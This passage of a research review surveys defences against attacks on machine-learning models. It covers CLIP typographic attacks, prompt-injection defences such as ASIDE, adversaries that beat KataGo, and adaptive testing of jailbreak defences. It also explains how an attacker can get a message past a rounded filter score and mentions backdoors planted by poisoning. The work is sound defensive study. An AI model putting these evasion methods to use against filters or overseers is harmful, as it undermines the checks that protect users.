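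The method also works on spurious cues. In a collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appeared only beside harmless lesions. A classifier was right on 87.5% of test pictures with patches and 61.5% of those without. After an edit based on ten cleaned pictures, the figures were 62.5% and 61.0%. The drop on pictures with patches is an improvement, because the classifier had been getting those answers from the patches. It still classifies skin lesions poorly and needs better training.

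A developer has to know what to remove before making a cleaned copy, so layer editing comes after the search for a trigger or cue and doesn't replace it.

### Disabling the parts that read text

CLIP called an apple an iPod because of a handwritten label. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced this kind of failure to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. CLIP divides a picture into patches and gathers what it needs for classification in one extra summary token. The researchers scored each head by how much of its attention to the patches went to those containing text:

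text score = attention to patches with text ÷ attention to all patches,

added up over 10,000 pictures. They then switched off the highest-scoring heads' contributions to the summary token, one at a time. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point. No model lost more than 10.1% of its heads.

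For one of the five CLIP models, Dyslexify raised accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading labels from 54.4% to 71.0%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 79.76% to 79.52%. A rival method that adds a trained token to the text side of the model reached 62.2% on the labelled photographs, but it did much better than Dyslexify on another collection (82.8%, compared with 60.6%).

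Hufe and colleagues also tested whether the heads cause the failure. They varied how the heads split attention between the picture and the summary token itself. The less attention went to the picture, the less often the written word determined the model's answer.

The repair suits a model that doesn't need to read text. Written words cut the accuracy of one skin-cancer classifier by up to 22 percentage points, and the repair restored up to 19. The repair would be a bad choice for a car that has to read road signs. It may also do little for chatbots that accept images, because many of them use the individual patches as well as the summary token, so the words can still affect the output.

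### Marking instructions and data differently

The tags around a web page mark where the text came from, but the style of the text can influence a language model more than the tags do. A word also has the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network, whether it comes from the user or a web page. The model has to infer the word's source from the tags and carry that information through every later layer.

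Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the difference into the embedding itself. The surrounding software already knows which text is data, such as the body of an email. For each word of data, it takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*).

A word that enters as (3, 1) in an instruction therefore enters as (−1, 3) in an email. The rotation preserves the distances between words, so the data keeps its internal structure. The model needs no extra weights, but it does need fine-tuning to learn to use rotated words. The researchers fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks.

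The test for separation placed an unrelated command in either the instruction or the data. A model scored well if it carried out the command only when it appeared in the instruction. ASIDE raised the score by 12 to 44 percentage points across six models. The comparison models already had special markers around the instruction and the data, and a prompt explaining them, so the gain came from marking every word rather than from giving the model new information.

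Hidden commands succeeded less often on average: the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks, from 45.6% to 28.1% on another, and from 45% to 36% on a third. ASIDE gave little or no protection on two of the four sets in which the user was the attacker. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words ordinary embeddings and changed nothing else, attacks succeeded almost twice as often. This is good evidence that the rotation itself provides the protection.

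*Heads of Security* (2026) later adapted ASIDE to reasoning models and measured an attack success rate of 8.7%, but the models became worse at using tools. That is a serious drawback, because a hijacked agent does most of its damage through tools. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that an older design, which adds a learned set of numbers to each word's numerical representation instead of rotating it, does better than ASIDE against direct attacks on one model. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) tests a model that tracks where text came from, and reports no successful attacks on three test sets unlike its training data, compared with attack success rates of 17% to 24% for the undefended model.

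These results come from existing collections of attacks, and an attacker who knows the design may succeed more often. ASIDE also relies on the software to label the text correctly. An email program can do this easily, but a chatbot may receive a question and a pasted document in the same message.

### Go programs that kept losing

Programs that play the board game Go show how a repair can work against every known attack and still fail. In 2023, researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games, although the adversary loses to human amateurs. This happened even though Go programs seem easier to protect than chatbots, because they play far better than any human and an opponent can only make legal moves.

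Go players capture stones by surrounding them. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo evaluates most positions very well but doesn't detect that its ring is in danger. People can easily learn to defend against this trick.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The third was a different type of network. The researchers then trained adversaries against each repaired program. Search steps measure how much the program looked ahead before each move.

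| Repair | Attack that followed | Adversary's win rate | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | New trick without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions | New kind of ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Practice on both of those attacks too | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary in the contest | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from outside the contest | 81% | 512 |
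| Different network | New kind of ring | 78% | 65,536 |

The first repair stopped the original adversary completely. But finding the new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The nine rounds gave similar results. Each new version of KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, but a separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, found another ring attack that worked.

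The repairs made attacks harder. The outside adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps. But nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring, which look almost the same to a person. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings but not rings in general.

The third repair tested an explanation for this. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network like KataGo's might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a program around a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program learned only from games against itself, so it couldn't have picked up the weakness from KataGo's games.

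The new program reached the level of top human players but still lost to the ring attack. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 search steps. The convolutional design was therefore not the root cause, although a much deeper transformer might do better.

Both networks received the whole board, so they had all the information they needed, unlike the filter that read only responses. When a model already has the information it needs, a change of architecture rests on a guess about the cause, and the developer has to test that guess like any other. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is the way these programs train. A program that plays only against itself rarely meets an opponent that sets this kind of trap, so it may never have to learn a better rule. They suggest training against a more varied group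 of opponents, or finding ways to generate attacks with less computation, since the adversaries in the nine rounds used 18 times as much as the defences.

### Retesting with attackers who know the repair

If Tseng's team had rerun only the original attack, the first repair would have looked perfect. A fair test gives the attackers the repaired model, tells them how the repair works and lets them search again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found that none of 12 published defences for language models held up under such tests.

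Dyslexify has not faced this kind of test. Hufe and colleagues call it infeasible because an attacker can't adjust written words by following a gradient. But an attacker could instead try many words, sizes and positions and keep whatever works, and that would also be an informed attack.

A repair can stop even an informed attack such as PGD without removing the weakness. PGD follows the slope of the model's loss, so it can fail if the repair flattens that slope. Suppose a filter blocks messages with a suspicion score of at least 0.5, and a message scores 0.7. An attacker who can see the score finds that a small change lowers it to 0.69, and continues in that direction. If the developer rounds the score to 0 or 1, the small change no longer affects the score the attacker sees, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a version of the message that scores 0.49 before rounding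 still gets through, and an attacker can find it by calculating slopes on a copy of the filter without rounding.

Testers should therefore also try attacks that don't use slopes, and attacks built on an undefended copy of the model. If either works better than PGD on the repaired model, the repair is probably hiding the slope. PGD should succeed nearly every time when the attacker may change the input without limit. If it doesn't, the attack is failing to find changes that must exist.

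*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) tests a defence that inserts a sparse autoencoder into a language model, so that later layers receive a version of the internal state rebuilt from a small number of features. The rebuilding may remove details that an attack relies on. Across six models, the median success rate of a gradient-based attack fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. According to the text, the attacks were optimised against the defended models, but one figure caption seems to give the same numbers for attacks built on the undefended models, which would be a weaker test.

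The attacker can calculate slopes straight through the autoencoder, so the researchers argue that the defence doesn't hide them. These slopes may still be of little use, because the autoencoder sets most features to zero and the slope through a feature at zero is also zero. The attacker therefore can't tell from them which inactive features to switch on. A second attack that doesn't use slopes gives better evidence for the defence, and its median success rate also fell, from 19.35% to 9.7%.

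The researchers also ran the slope-based attack for 1,500 steps instead of 500. The extra steps did not make attacks built on the undefended models more successful against the defended ones. But for attacks built on one defended Llama model, the success rate against the undefended version rose from 24% to 64%. This suggests that 500 steps were too few to test the defence rigorously.

The position of the autoencoder also matters. In a Gemma model, attacks built on the undefended version succeeded 0.9% of the time with the autoencoder at layer 5 and 51.4% with it at layer 35. But at layer 5, the model gave harmful answers to 12.2% of plain requests with no attack. The average success rate of ready-made jailbreaks fell from 23.2% to 16.0% when scored by one automated judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% when scored by another.

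### Protection outside the model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies shouldn't start by making their models robust. They compare the cost of errors with and without a robust model. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *z* the accuracy a robust model gives up, and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Ignoring the cost of training, the robust model is then worthwhile if

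*c*ₐ × *p* × (*A* − *z*) > *c*ₙ × (1 − *p*) × *z*.

The left side is what the company saves on attacks, and the right side is what it loses on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to *z* < *A* × *p*. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, an accuracy of about 86.3% is enough. The result depends heavily on *p* and on the relative cost of a successful attack, and few companies know either. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which would also help estimate *p*.

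Companies can often lower *p* more cheaply than they can raise robustness. They can require a credit card or an access key, add hand-written rules that are hard to bypass, or retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. The rest of the system may also defeat an attack that works on the model alone. One research team designed a printed sticker that, when worn on a hat, stops a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. But someone could crop the sticker out of the picture, and wearing it in public would attract unwanted attention.

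Attackers may also have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis can probably alter the patient's written record instead, which a robust image classifier would not prevent.

The argument is less convincing for data poisoning, which Raff and colleagues consider unrealistic for most companies. They recommend cryptographically signing each training example and its label, so that nobody can change either one unnoticed after a company has collected them. But language model developers collect text written by strangers, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Signing those documents after collection wouldn't reveal that they were poisoned.

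Raff and colleagues make an exception for products that attackers can analyze on their own computers. Anyone could buy Cylance's antivirus software and study it for as long as they liked, and Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable repairs in that case. They also see a need for robust models after a break-in that exposes the model or its training data.

For agents, the most useful safeguard outside the model may be a limit on what the software lets them do. A prompt injection can't make an agent send out a private file if the agent has no permission to send files. This protection works even if the model can't tell who an instruction comes from, but the user can no longer have the agent send files.
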